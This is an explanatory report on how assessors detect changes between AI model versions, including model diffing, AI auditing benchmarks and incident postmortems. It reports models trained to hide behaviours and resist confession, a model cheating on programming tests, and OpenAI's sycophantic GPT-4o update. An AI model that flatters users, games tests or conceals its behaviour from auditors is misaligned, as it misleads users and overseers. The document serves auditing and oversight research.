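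Even without artificial shifts, the alert reached its highest level, "critical", in 2011 and stayed there through 2018. Borrowers and lending standards had changed a great deal, and Solozobov describes using one model for 11 years as a stress test. An alert already at its maximum cannot show further deterioration, and from 2012, adding artificial shifts to the inputs did not change the severity rating.

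In another version, Solozobov left the inputs alone and reversed the outcomes of up to 25% of loans. The readings of all four monitors stayed the same because none of them uses outcomes. Solozobov therefore recommends regular audits with true labels alongside the monitors.

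## Examining what changed inside the model

Suppose the bank retrains its model. An audit with true labels shows that the new version makes slightly fewer errors, but it also refuses some applicants whom the old one would have approved. Output tests can confirm that the model has changed, and the audit gives its error rate, but neither shows why it refuses these applicants. If it has begun to rely on applicants' postcodes, the assessor may need to check again for discrimination. If it has learned that people with a certain kind of loan now default more often, the refusals may be justified.

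### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts who inspect a model cannot say why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ordinary opacity concerns a single version, so methods that explain one version do not remove update opacity. A doctor might learn which symptoms led to a diagnostic system's answer today without learning why it gave a different answer for an identical patient last month. Two hospitals' copies of the system can also disagree in this way if each hospital retrains its copy on its own patients.

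A change to an opaque system can also be easy to explain. Suppose the bank lowers the highest risk of default it will accept from 10% to 8%. Even if no one can explain how the model arrived at 9% for an applicant, anyone who knows about the new limit can explain why the bank would have approved her in January and refused her in June. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends the concept to changes like this one, which affect a system's outputs without altering the model. It describes three ways users can be left without usable information about a change. The provider may never have recorded what changed, the record may be unavailable when the user needs it, or it may be too technical to act on. A comparison tool can supply missing information, but it cannot ensure that anyone passes it on or explains it well.

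Hatherley gives three reasons to expect more of a model than of human experts, who also change their advice without saying why. Experts can answer questions about the change, while a model may affect millions of decisions and is more sensitive to small alterations. Even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model, so the provider's description of an update is a poor guide to its effects.

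Hatherley disputes the view, held by others, that the reasons for a change don't matter if the new version passes its tests, arguing that a more accurate model can still lead to worse decisions if it surprises the people who work with it. Tests are also limited because an assessor can check whether an update has harmed a particular group of people only after identifying the group.

### Finding the groups that changed

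Suppose the retrained model corrects 60 of the old version's mistakes on 1,000 applicants but makes 50 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, just as it would if the model had corrected ten mistakes and made no new ones. To tell these cases apart, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, subtract the new version's loss from the old version's loss on each example:

*D* = old loss − new loss

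The average of *D* is the overall improvement, and its standard deviation measures how unevenly the update affected the examples. Both retrained models have an average of 0.01, but the standard deviation is about 0.33 for the first and 0.10 for the second. When OpenAI updated a GPT-3 model in 2022, its answers got better on 21.2% of the researchers' questions and worse on 14%.

A ChangeList is a report of the groups of examples on which two versions perform differently. The assessor needs outputs from both versions and a labelled dataset, but no access to the models' internals. For images, the method works as follows:

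1. A separate model converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists.
2. A clustering program looks for groups of similar images on which the two versions' errors differ.
3. Software proposes a description for each group, such as "people skiing".
4. A person corrects the description and labels a small sample of images to check how well it fits the group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues applied this method to updates of three commercial image-tagging services between 2020 and 2022. They found 63 cases in which a service became significantly less accurate on a group of images, although two of the three services improved overall. Google's service improved overall, but its accuracy at detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 percentage points. It also became 17.7 points less accurate at tagging people in black-and-white photographs, which could matter to a newspaper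 with an old picture archive.

The lists were far from complete. The groups explained only 16.7% of the variation in *D* for one service, 12.4% for Google and 5.3% for Microsoft. A group missing from a ChangeList may therefore still have changed.

Searching many possible groups can also turn up patterns that are due to chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) examines this problem in audits that look for patterns in a single model's errors. The researchers shuffled the errors at random 50,000 times, so any pattern the audit then found was false. On one set of questions, the audit reported at least one pattern 22.6% of the time with 100 decoys for comparison, and 9.8% of the time with 1,000. Checking each pattern on data held back from the search reduced these rates to 8.4% and 3.7%. A ChangeList should be checked on fresh data in the same way.

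### Describing the differences in words

When a language model writes long replies, it may be unclear what counts as an error, so an assessor can ask another language model to describe how the old and new versions' replies differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real conversations to two models, and a third model described the differences between each pair of replies. Software then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group in a sentence, such as "the new version uses tables more often". An AI judge checked these summaries on 500 new prompts.

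Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. A feature might be active whenever the text contains table symbols, for example. The autoencoder was attached to a model that read both sets of replies, so the method needed no access to the internals of the models being compared.

In the first test, the researchers compared a small Qwen model with a version trained to give risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The resulting description applied to only 17 of the new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. Only the plain language-model method detected that the retrained version's average reply had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

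In the second test, training had taught a Gemma model to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this, though both detected real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption had never appeared explicitly in the replies, so no comparison of those replies could have revealed it. Better prompts might have brought it out, but to choose them an assessor would need some idea of what to look for.

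The researchers also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whose true differences were unknown. Both methods indicated that the newer release used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Overall, the simple method did about as well as the autoencoder and described broader differences in behaviour. Kempf and colleagues consider both methods useful to outside testers, but think they need more rigorous testing before they can serve as safety audits on their own.

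### Comparing explanations before and after

When a model makes decisions from a list of facts, an assessor can compare how much each fact counted before and after an update. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP divide a model's score among its inputs. They might give these results for one of the bank's applicants, in points above or below an average applicant:

| Input | January version | June version |
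|---|---|---|
| Income | +8 | +3 |
| Existing debt | −4 | −5 |
| Years in current job | +2 | +2 |
| Postcode | 0 | −6 |
| Total | +6 | −6 |

The postcode accounts for half of the 12-point fall, so the assessor has a reason to investigate it. Hatherley argues that standard explanations cannot reduce update opacity because they cover only the current version. A provider that has kept the old version can run the same method on both, as in this example, but this still produces two separate explanations. Hatherley would like to see a "bi-factual" explanation, which directly explains why two versions gave different outputs. Researchers have done little work on such methods.

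The main objection is that an attribution only approximates the model's computation. Hatherley cites research in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), which examined how people react to changed explanations, cites further reasons for caution. In one study, two models that agreed on a prediction did not necessarily rely on more similar features than two that disagreed. In another, different explanation methods usually disagreed with each other.

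An assessor can guard against some of these errors by using the same method on both versions and then testing the result. If the postcode lowers the June score, changing only the postcode should alter that score but have little effect in the January version. This test shows whether the suspected difference affects the model's decisions, but not how the model uses postcodes.

### Activation differences, step by step

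Model diffing is a search for internal differences between two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to how software developers review the changed lines of code instead of rereading the whole program. They suggest it could have flagged the excessive agreeableness of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. Because it does not require a list of behaviours to test, it might find changes no one had thought to look for.

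One of the simplest methods is the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) present in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Fine-tuning changes these numbers, even on text unrelated to the new training data.

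The method first runs 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through the original and fine-tuned models. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences over all the texts. Suppose there were three texts and two activations. If the first activation rose by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and the second changed by +0.2, −0.3 and +0.1, the average difference would be (0.3, 0). The changes in the second activation cancel out, leaving only the consistent rise in the first.

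The next step is to turn the average difference into words. A technique called Patchscope gives the model a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The model would normally continue by repeating the last word. When the researchers insert the average difference at that point, the model instead produces words related to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary".

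The researchers also add a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions. This technique, called steering, exaggerates what the fine-tuning taught the model. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When Minder and colleagues steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cat coffee".

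Finally, an AI agent based on GPT-5 reads the words and the steered replies, forms a theory about the training and tests it by questioning both models. Minder and colleagues tried this on 33 models with known changes, including false beliefs, harmful advice and secret words. Another AI model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. For the baking model, the description had to identify the general subject to earn a 2, and specific false facts, such as the wrong oven temperature, to earn a higher grade.

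| Evidence given to the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Activation differences clearly helped, but these models were unusually easy to investigate because narrow training on one subject had left a strong trace in each. When the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues present their result partly as a warning that narrowly trained models are poor stand-ins for real ones. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would explain a provider's routine update, which usually combines many kinds of training data.

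The experiment does not provide a false alarm rate either, because all 33 models had a planted change. An assessor would want to know what the agent reports when it compares two identical versions.

### Crosscoders and a simpler rival

Averaging can cancel out a change that appears only in certain contexts. A crosscoder instead tries to describe the activations of both models with one shared dictionary of features. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but each feature has two sets of numbers, one for rebuilding the old model's activations and one for the new model's. The length of each set (the square root of the sum of its squares) indicates how strongly that model uses the feature:

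share for the new model = new length / (old length + new length)

If a feature has a length of 0.9 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one, its share is 0.9, which suggests that the update introduced it. A share near 0.5 means that both versions use the feature about equally.

Crosscoders can report differences that do not exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two causes, both due to a penalty that discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once. The penalty can shrink a feature's length in the old model to zero even though the old model uses it. The crosscoder can also describe the same concept differently for each model. For example, it might use one feature for "loan refusal" in the new model but combine "loan" and "refusal" in the old one, which makes an old concept look new. Later crosscoders avoid this penalty by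 keeping only the most active features.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. A crosscoder is trained to rebuild the activations as accurately as possible, and a narrow change affects so few of them that leaving it out barely reduces accuracy. Jiralerspong and Bricken address this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, their version found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally reported more false differences. They consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous change is worse than checking a harmless one.

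The researchers also compared Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen. One feature found only in Qwen controlled whether its answers supported the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and it appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder. A feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four. But most features that seemed to belong to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers therefore recommend using crosscoders for a first screening and then testing each suspected difference.

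*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adds a term to the crosscoder's training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations. On ten models with known changes, the method found features related to the planted behaviour. Adding or subtracting these features altered the behaviour, which is better evidence of their role than a plausible label. But training took about 200 million tokens, and the results only matched those of the much simpler Activation Difference Lens.

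An even simpler method did better. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ignore the activations and compare only the two versions' logits, or token scores:

difference for a token = new logit − old logit

They calculate this for every token in the vocabulary at many positions in ordinary web text, note which tokens rose most at each position, and count how often each token makes the list. If "cake" keeps appearing on the list in texts about politics or football, the training probably concerned cakes. The method gave an AI agent more useful evidence than the Activation Difference Lens, whether the training was purely narrow or included up to twice as much unrelated text. On another set of models with planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases without any targeted questions.

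These results weaken the case for looking at activations, at least with current methods. The task is still not easy for outsiders, because Diff Mining needs logits for the whole vocabulary and endpoints usually return log probabilities for only a few tokens, if any.

### What the labels mean

A crosscoder outputs numbers, and someone has to decide what each feature represents. Usually an AI model reads the passages where the feature is most active and suggests a label. The label "refuses loans" might fit these passages even though the feature responds to formal language. Steering can expose this mistake, because adding the feature should make the model being examined more formal without making it refuse more loans.

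Even a well-tested label covers only part of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes two unsolved problems with model diffing: whether a dictionary of features faithfully represents the model's activity, and how to tell which features of a fine-tuned model are due to the fine-tuning. Steering shows that a feature can influence behaviour, but the update may also have changed things the dictionary leaves out.

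### AI systems as auditors

Many of these methods produce more evidence than a person could read, so researchers often give it to an AI agent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that such an agent might use. It tests them on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and then trained further to make it less likely to reveal that behaviour. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time, without comparing it with an earlier version, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

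The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. It did best, at 58.0%, with a black-box tool in which another AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Tools that used the model's internals helped with some of the easier models, but never as much as the best black-box tools. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with these internals-based tools than with chat alone.

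Part of the problem was how the agent used its evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool steered models towards honesty, which often produced false confessions. The agent then investigated these supposed faults, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

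Some of the agent's failures may have been due to the test models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models clearly showed their planted behaviour when checked against criteria set in advance. The models checked were smaller ones based on Qwen, however, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more than the original model did.

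The scoring also favoured the agent, because it did not penalise wrong guesses. An assessor given the agent's report would have up to ten suspicions to investigate, and even with the best tool there would be a 42% chance that all of them were wrong.

The best tools in AuditBench did not need the model's weights, so lack of access is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. But some changes may not appear in ordinary replies at all, as with the hidden assumption in the Gemma model. Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed that assumption. Providers can already compare a model's internals themselves. Jiralerspong and Bricken report, for example, that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of being tested during training. An outside assessor who wants this evidence has to negotiate access or trust the provider's analysis.

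An AI auditor is itself an opaque model, and its provider may update it between two assessments. If the auditor reports more problems in June than in January, the audited model may have got worse, or the auditor may have changed. Using a fixed version of the auditor and testing it regularly on models with known changes would both help. A second auditor from another company offers a further check. Minder and colleagues found no clear difference between agents based on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when both had the same evidence.

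Two auditors based on similar models may share blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses assumed probabilities, not data from real audits, to estimate how well an outside firm's AI auditor would perform if it came from the same model family as the system it audits. For three of four kinds of fault, the auditor had an 8.9% chance of finding and reporting a fault that the audited system had missed. The paper also recommends reporting any measured detection rate for an auditor alongside its rate of false reports. An assessor could estimate the false-report rate of an auditor that looks for changes between versions by giving it two copies of the same version and counting the differences it reports.

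## Human judgement: the case for it and how well people notice change

Once a tool has reported a change, someone has to decide whether the change is welcome. Suppose a ChangeList shows that the bank's retrained model now refuses more applicants who have recently changed jobs. To judge whether this is an improvement, the assessor needs to know what the developers were trying to achieve, how the job market has changed and what counts as fair treatment under the requirements. Brecker and colleagues see separating wanted from unwanted change as the assessor's task, with tools as support, but they doubt that people do it reliably.

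### The interview study and its view of tools

Their argument is based on 25 interviews with 26 experts, held between August and November 2022. Fourteen were technical staff in industry (such as machine learning engineers and data scientists), eight were researchers, and only four were assessors. They asked the experts how AI systems change, how this affects assessment and what can be done about it. They then labelled 529 passages in the transcripts by theme and identified eight problems that impermanence causes for assessment.

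The interviewees knew of tools for rechecking a system after an update, but thought them immature. They pointed out that such tools find deviations only after they occur, so a tool can limit further damage but cannot guarantee how the system will behave. Asked about guarantees, one consultant said the honest answer was "we hope and pray". Late detection can be expensive. Brecker and colleagues cite Zillow, an American property company whose pricing model overvalued houses because no one had adjusted it to a changing market. The company lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021.

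The interviewees also complained that each tool covers only part of a system. One might check for unusual input data, for example, without examining whether decisions have become unfair. But a round of learning can affect any part of the system, so assessors very often have to re-examine all of it. Staff also have to set up the tools in advance and run them, and the tools cost so much that some uses of AI would no longer be worth the money.

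Poor explainability makes the problem worse. Suppose an image-recognition system has learned to use the lighting in a factory as a clue to something else. When the lighting changes, its decisions change too, but the assessor may not realise that light was involved. Some organisations therefore prefer rule-based or probabilistic models to neural networks, giving up some performance to see what a model has learned. Brecker and colleagues do not want every organisation to do this, because complex models have benefits that simpler ones lack. They conclude that assessors of opaque models have to accept some uncertainty, even with tools.

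How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the use. The interviewees thought an organisation could reasonably decide not to pay to reassess a system that sorts tomatoes by colour, but not one that decides on loans or job applications.

The study appeared in November 2025, but its verdict on tools dates from 2022. The last interviews took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they predate all the language model tests described above. The complaint about cost is the most outdated, because log probability tracking costs cents per endpoint per year, though collecting true labels is still expensive. The complaint about timing is now only partly right. A provider can compare two versions before release, but an outsider who learns of an update only when it is live still has to wait for the deviation, as does anyone watching for accidental change. Partial coverage is still a problem,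 since tests that detect a new model do not measure harm.

The sample also limits the study's conclusions. Most of the 26 experts worked in Europe and only four were assessors, so the study mainly reflects the views of people who build or study AI systems. Interviews are good for finding out what kinds of problem occur, but not how often. Brecker and colleagues did not measure how well any tool or person detects a change.

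### Recognising an unannounced change

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people can tell that the model behind a service has changed. They recruited 252 participants online and asked them to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight rounds, a participant saw a portrait and a ranked list of similar faces from an archive, and looked for other photographs of the same person. The list came from one of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. Software chose the model at random each round, and participants were not told which one it was. From the second round on, they judged whether the model had changed since the previous round.

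The two models behaved very differently. The older one returned 378 faces on average and the newer one only 20, and the newer one ranked correct matches much higher. Even so, participants were right in only 48.87% of the 1,764 comparisons:

| | Answered "changed" | Answered "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Model had changed | 57% | 43% |
| Model had not changed | 62% | 38% |

Participants reported a change in 57% of the comparisons where the model had changed (their power) and in 62% of those where it had not (their false alarm rate). These figures imply that the model had changed in about 56% of comparisons, so answering "changed" every time would have scored better than the participants did.

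According to Mohanty and colleagues, participants judged mainly by how accurate the results seemed. The comparison screen also showed the number of results and the waiting time, which the researchers lengthened to 12 seconds in some rounds. Neither had a significant effect on the answers. A program that counted the results would probably have told the two models apart easily.

An assessor would have an easier task than the participants, because an assessor can send both versions the same inputs. Nearly every round of the experiment used a new portrait, so participants could not know whether an odd list was due to the model or the photograph. They were also ordinary users with no previous experience of either model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that casual users can miss a large change, but weak evidence about trained assessors.

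The participants' ratings were more informative than their guesses. After each round they rated the model's accuracy on a scale from −100 to 100, and the newer model averaged 34 points compared with 18 for the older one. Based on the reported statistics, about 210 independent ratings of each version would be enough to detect this difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. A provider could therefore learn from its users' ratings that a model had changed even if no individual user knew.

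The switch also affected how people worked. With the newer model, they scrolled through about 12 fewer results and spent 17 seconds less on each search. They found 63% of the correct matches in the results, compared with 56% with the older model, but were no better at avoiding wrong ones. Assessors may detect change better from records of users' behaviour than by asking users whether they have noticed anything.

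In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, to keep a diary for two weeks. The site let them switch between the same two models, which it labelled "old" and "new". Each user investigated ten photographs. They preferred the new model for 54 of the 100 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination of both for 19.

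The users were experienced and the site had told them about the update, but they disagreed about what had changed. One thought the new model concentrated on the eyes and nose, another on hairstyle, and another on facial hair. Some felt that the old model was slower, probably because it gave them more faces to look through, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. One believed that the new model could read writing on the photographs. An assessor who interviewed these users might get a clear account of which model they liked, but should not rely on their explanations of how the models differed.

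### Trusting an update too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Some experts in the interview study feared that human assessors would rely blindly on a system because it had been right before and experts had trained it. Assessors may also overlook a biased decision because it resembles decisions the organisation has always made. Brecker and colleagues recommend diverse teams or outside assessors, who are less likely to regard past decisions as normal.

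In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied the closely related habit of assuming that an update must be an improvement. Their 280 participants helped train an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a simple computer game. In each of five rounds, a participant corrected some of the agent's moves, and software proposed a new version that fitted the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new versions play before choosing between them. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

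Some participants watched both versions on the board where they had just made their corrections. When the new version was worse across the game's 18 boards, 42.0% of their choices were correct. Others watched the two versions on the board where their scores differed most, and 72.7% of their choices were correct. The familiar board was still more popular as an explanation, because participants felt it helped them see the effect of their corrections. A reviewer's satisfaction with a demonstration is therefore a poor guide to how well it supports a decision.

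Expecting an update to help is often reasonable. In a group that received every update automatically, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score. This expectation is harmful in the remaining cases, which an assessor most needs to find.

A tool can counteract the habit by choosing examples where the two versions differ most. But to find those examples, the tool must be able to score both versions, so this works only where people have agreed on what counts as success. The participants were also members of the public judging an agent they had trained themselves, and they may have wanted to believe their corrections had worked. An independent auditor has less reason to favour the new version, although Solomon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people kept trusting a model after an update made it less accurate.

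### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Public AI services have far more users than any experiment has participants, and many people use them for hours a day. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's infrastructure that made its Claude models worse. On 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8%, began to go to servers configured for much longer texts. Some users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the complaints it normally receives.

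Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the earlier fault much more common, and it peaked two days later. By then the number of complaints had prompted an investigation. Anthropic had corrected all three faults on its own service by 16 September.

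Users noticed and reported a decline caused by these faults, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Chauvin and colleagues describe the faults as unnoticed for weeks, which is true only of the company's tests. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared, which made the faults hard to reproduce.

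Users' reports had weaknesses of their own. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and most people had no problems, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, no one immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. Some of the earliest complaints may have been about ordinary variation, since the faults affected so few requests.

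The users' advantage was their large number. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so an unlucky user could get a series of poor answers. A small automated test would probably have missed the fault in its early stages. B3IT sends 15 requests for each check, and if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, 15 independent requests have only about an 11% chance of including one that is. Even then, one odd reply would not usually be enough to raise an alarm.

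Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, which it said it would run continuously on its live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters. It still asks users for reports because specific examples helped it isolate the faults.

### OpenAI's agreeable update

At OpenAI, some people noticed a problem with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, but the company gave more weight to its metrics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update, which made the model too eager to please. The new version did well in most of the company's automated evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives two groups different versions and compares their reactions, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

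OpenAI also has expert testers who talk at length with each new model before release. Some felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but none of its release tests measured it.

OpenAI released the update based on users' reactions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to restore the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

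The misleading metrics were partly based on human judgement too. Users in the A/B test had responded well to the new version, which OpenAI later withdrew. Its training had also rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes this probably made the model more agreeable. Someone who enjoys a flattering answer may rate it highly, while a tester who tries many different conversations has a better chance of noticing that the model agrees with everyone. In the face-recognition experiment, users' average ratings did favour the model that really was more accurate. Collecting many people's ratings can reveal that two versions differ, but the preferred version may still be the worse one.

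Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, explains why a company might hesitate to act on its testers' unease. Odd models are common during development, and a tester may struggle to say what is wrong with one. OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of other signals to consider, and overriding them because of a feeling would have seemed risky. The company has not reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot estimate their false alarm rate. OpenAI now accepts that releasing the update was the wrong decision and has promised to let such concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

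### Similar cases in 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model spends less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly lower ability, much shorter waits |
| Software deletes old reasoning after a break, but a bug repeats the deletion at every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
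| New instruction tells the model to keep its messages short | 16 April | 20 April | No decline over several weeks |

Anthropic had used the product itself to tell users about the first change. The bug was harder to identify, and users noticed only that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Some users felt that Anthropic had at first pretended nothing was wrong. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, but neither they nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the complaints, partly because two unrelated changes had made the bug harder to reproduce. Many staff were also using a different version from the public one.

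After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed that the instruction about length had reduced performance by 3%. Users would find a drop that small very hard to notice. The bug had got past several human code reviewers. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code, along with related code for context, the model found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

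All three changes were to the product and did not affect the API that customers' own software uses. A tool monitoring Claude through the API would therefore have correctly reported no change while users of Claude Code were getting worse results. Assessors of an AI product have to test it as customers use it, including the instructions and software around the model.

Users sometimes complain that a system has got worse when it has no serious fault. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarked on one of Anthropic's 2025 faults because such complaints so often turn out to be unfounded. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its programming tool, had been getting worse. Tibo (2025), writing for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that they had found several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault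 that would explain a steady decline. The users were partly right, but their impressions gave little indication of what to fix.

After the release of GPT-5.1, a safety researcher at OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT had mentioned "goblins" and "gremlins" a few times, and asked for both words to be included in a check of the model's language. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, but did not consider the increases especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed an even larger rise. This time, OpenAI's analysis linked the habit to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality.

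The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A reward used in training had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures, and the habit then spread to other personalities. No one would have thought to count goblins without the researcher's impression, though the impression alone could not have established any of these findings.

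### Which changes people and tools catch

These cases suggest that people are most useful for noticing changes that no one has thought to measure. They can recognise flattery, forgetfulness or an odd choice of words without a definition or a threshold. Many users can also find a fault that affects only certain servers or unusual requests, because together they try far more situations than a test covers. But people need to see enough of the system's behaviour to know what is normal. The bank's applicants mostly see one decision each, so even if the model began to refuse twice as many reliable borrowers, no single applicant could tell.

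Tools do better than people when the change is small or spread over many cases. A loan officer is unlikely to notice that the error rate has risen from 10% to 12%, or that the model's scores have shifted slightly for everyone. A tool can detect these changes if it has enough data, and it compares every case in the same way, however busy or trusting its users are. It can also detect when a model has been replaced by one whose answers seem just as good. But a tool will miss a change in anything it does not measure, as OpenAI's release tests did with sycophancy.

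Automation makes people less likely to notice a fault. A programmer quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working with Claude Code directly, but in an automated process it may go unnoticed until three tasks later. A bank that let its model approve loans with no one reading the files would have the same problem. Complaints would decrease as fewer people saw the model's work, and an assessor might take the decrease as a sign that the model was stable.

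Some changes are hard for both people and tools to catch. If the bank's model refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank never learns of the mistake. A monitoring tool has no repayment outcome to check the refusal against, and a loan officer sees only another refusal. The bank could get the missing evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, but it would lose money on some of them, and someone would have to decide how much the evidence is worth.

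When people notice something, the bank needs a way to use it. Anthropic had many complaints in August 2025, but no clear way to connect them to recent changes in its systems. The bank could record each complaint with its date, case type and model version, and use software to look for sudden increases after an update. A loan officer who suspected that the model had become harsher towards self-employed applicants could ask for a count, as OpenAI's researcher did with goblins.

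## How much uncertainty remains after a tool reports

Suppose the bank uses a hosted language model to summarise loan applications, and an assessor has certified the service. One requirement is that no more than 1 summary in 10,000 mentions a default that never happened. A month later, the assessor tests the endpoint, and the test raises no alarm. The doubt that remains about whether the service still meets its requirements is the residual uncertainty. It depends on four questions:

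1. Has the model changed?
2. If it has, did the change matter?
3. Did the test cover the behaviour that the requirement concerns?
4. Will the finding still hold tomorrow?

The interviews by Brecker and colleagues could not show how much uncertainty tools remove. Published results allow a rough estimate of how much uncertainty tools remove about whether the model has changed.

### Whether the model changed

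The assessor needs a starting estimate of how often models change. The tracking study by Chauvin and colleagues detected 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about 7.2% a month. Suppose, for illustration, that the assessor's monthly test has a power of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 10,000 such months, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changed | 648 | 72 | 720 |
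| Model did not change | 464 | 8,816 | 9,280 |
| Total | 1,112 | 8,888 | 10,000 |

The probability that the system changed in a given month falls from 7.2% to about 0.8% (72 of 8,888 months) if the tool reports nothing, and rises to about 58% (648 of 1,112) if it raises an alarm. More than two in five alarms would be false, even though the tool raises an alarm in only 5% of months without a change, because those months are much more common than months with one.

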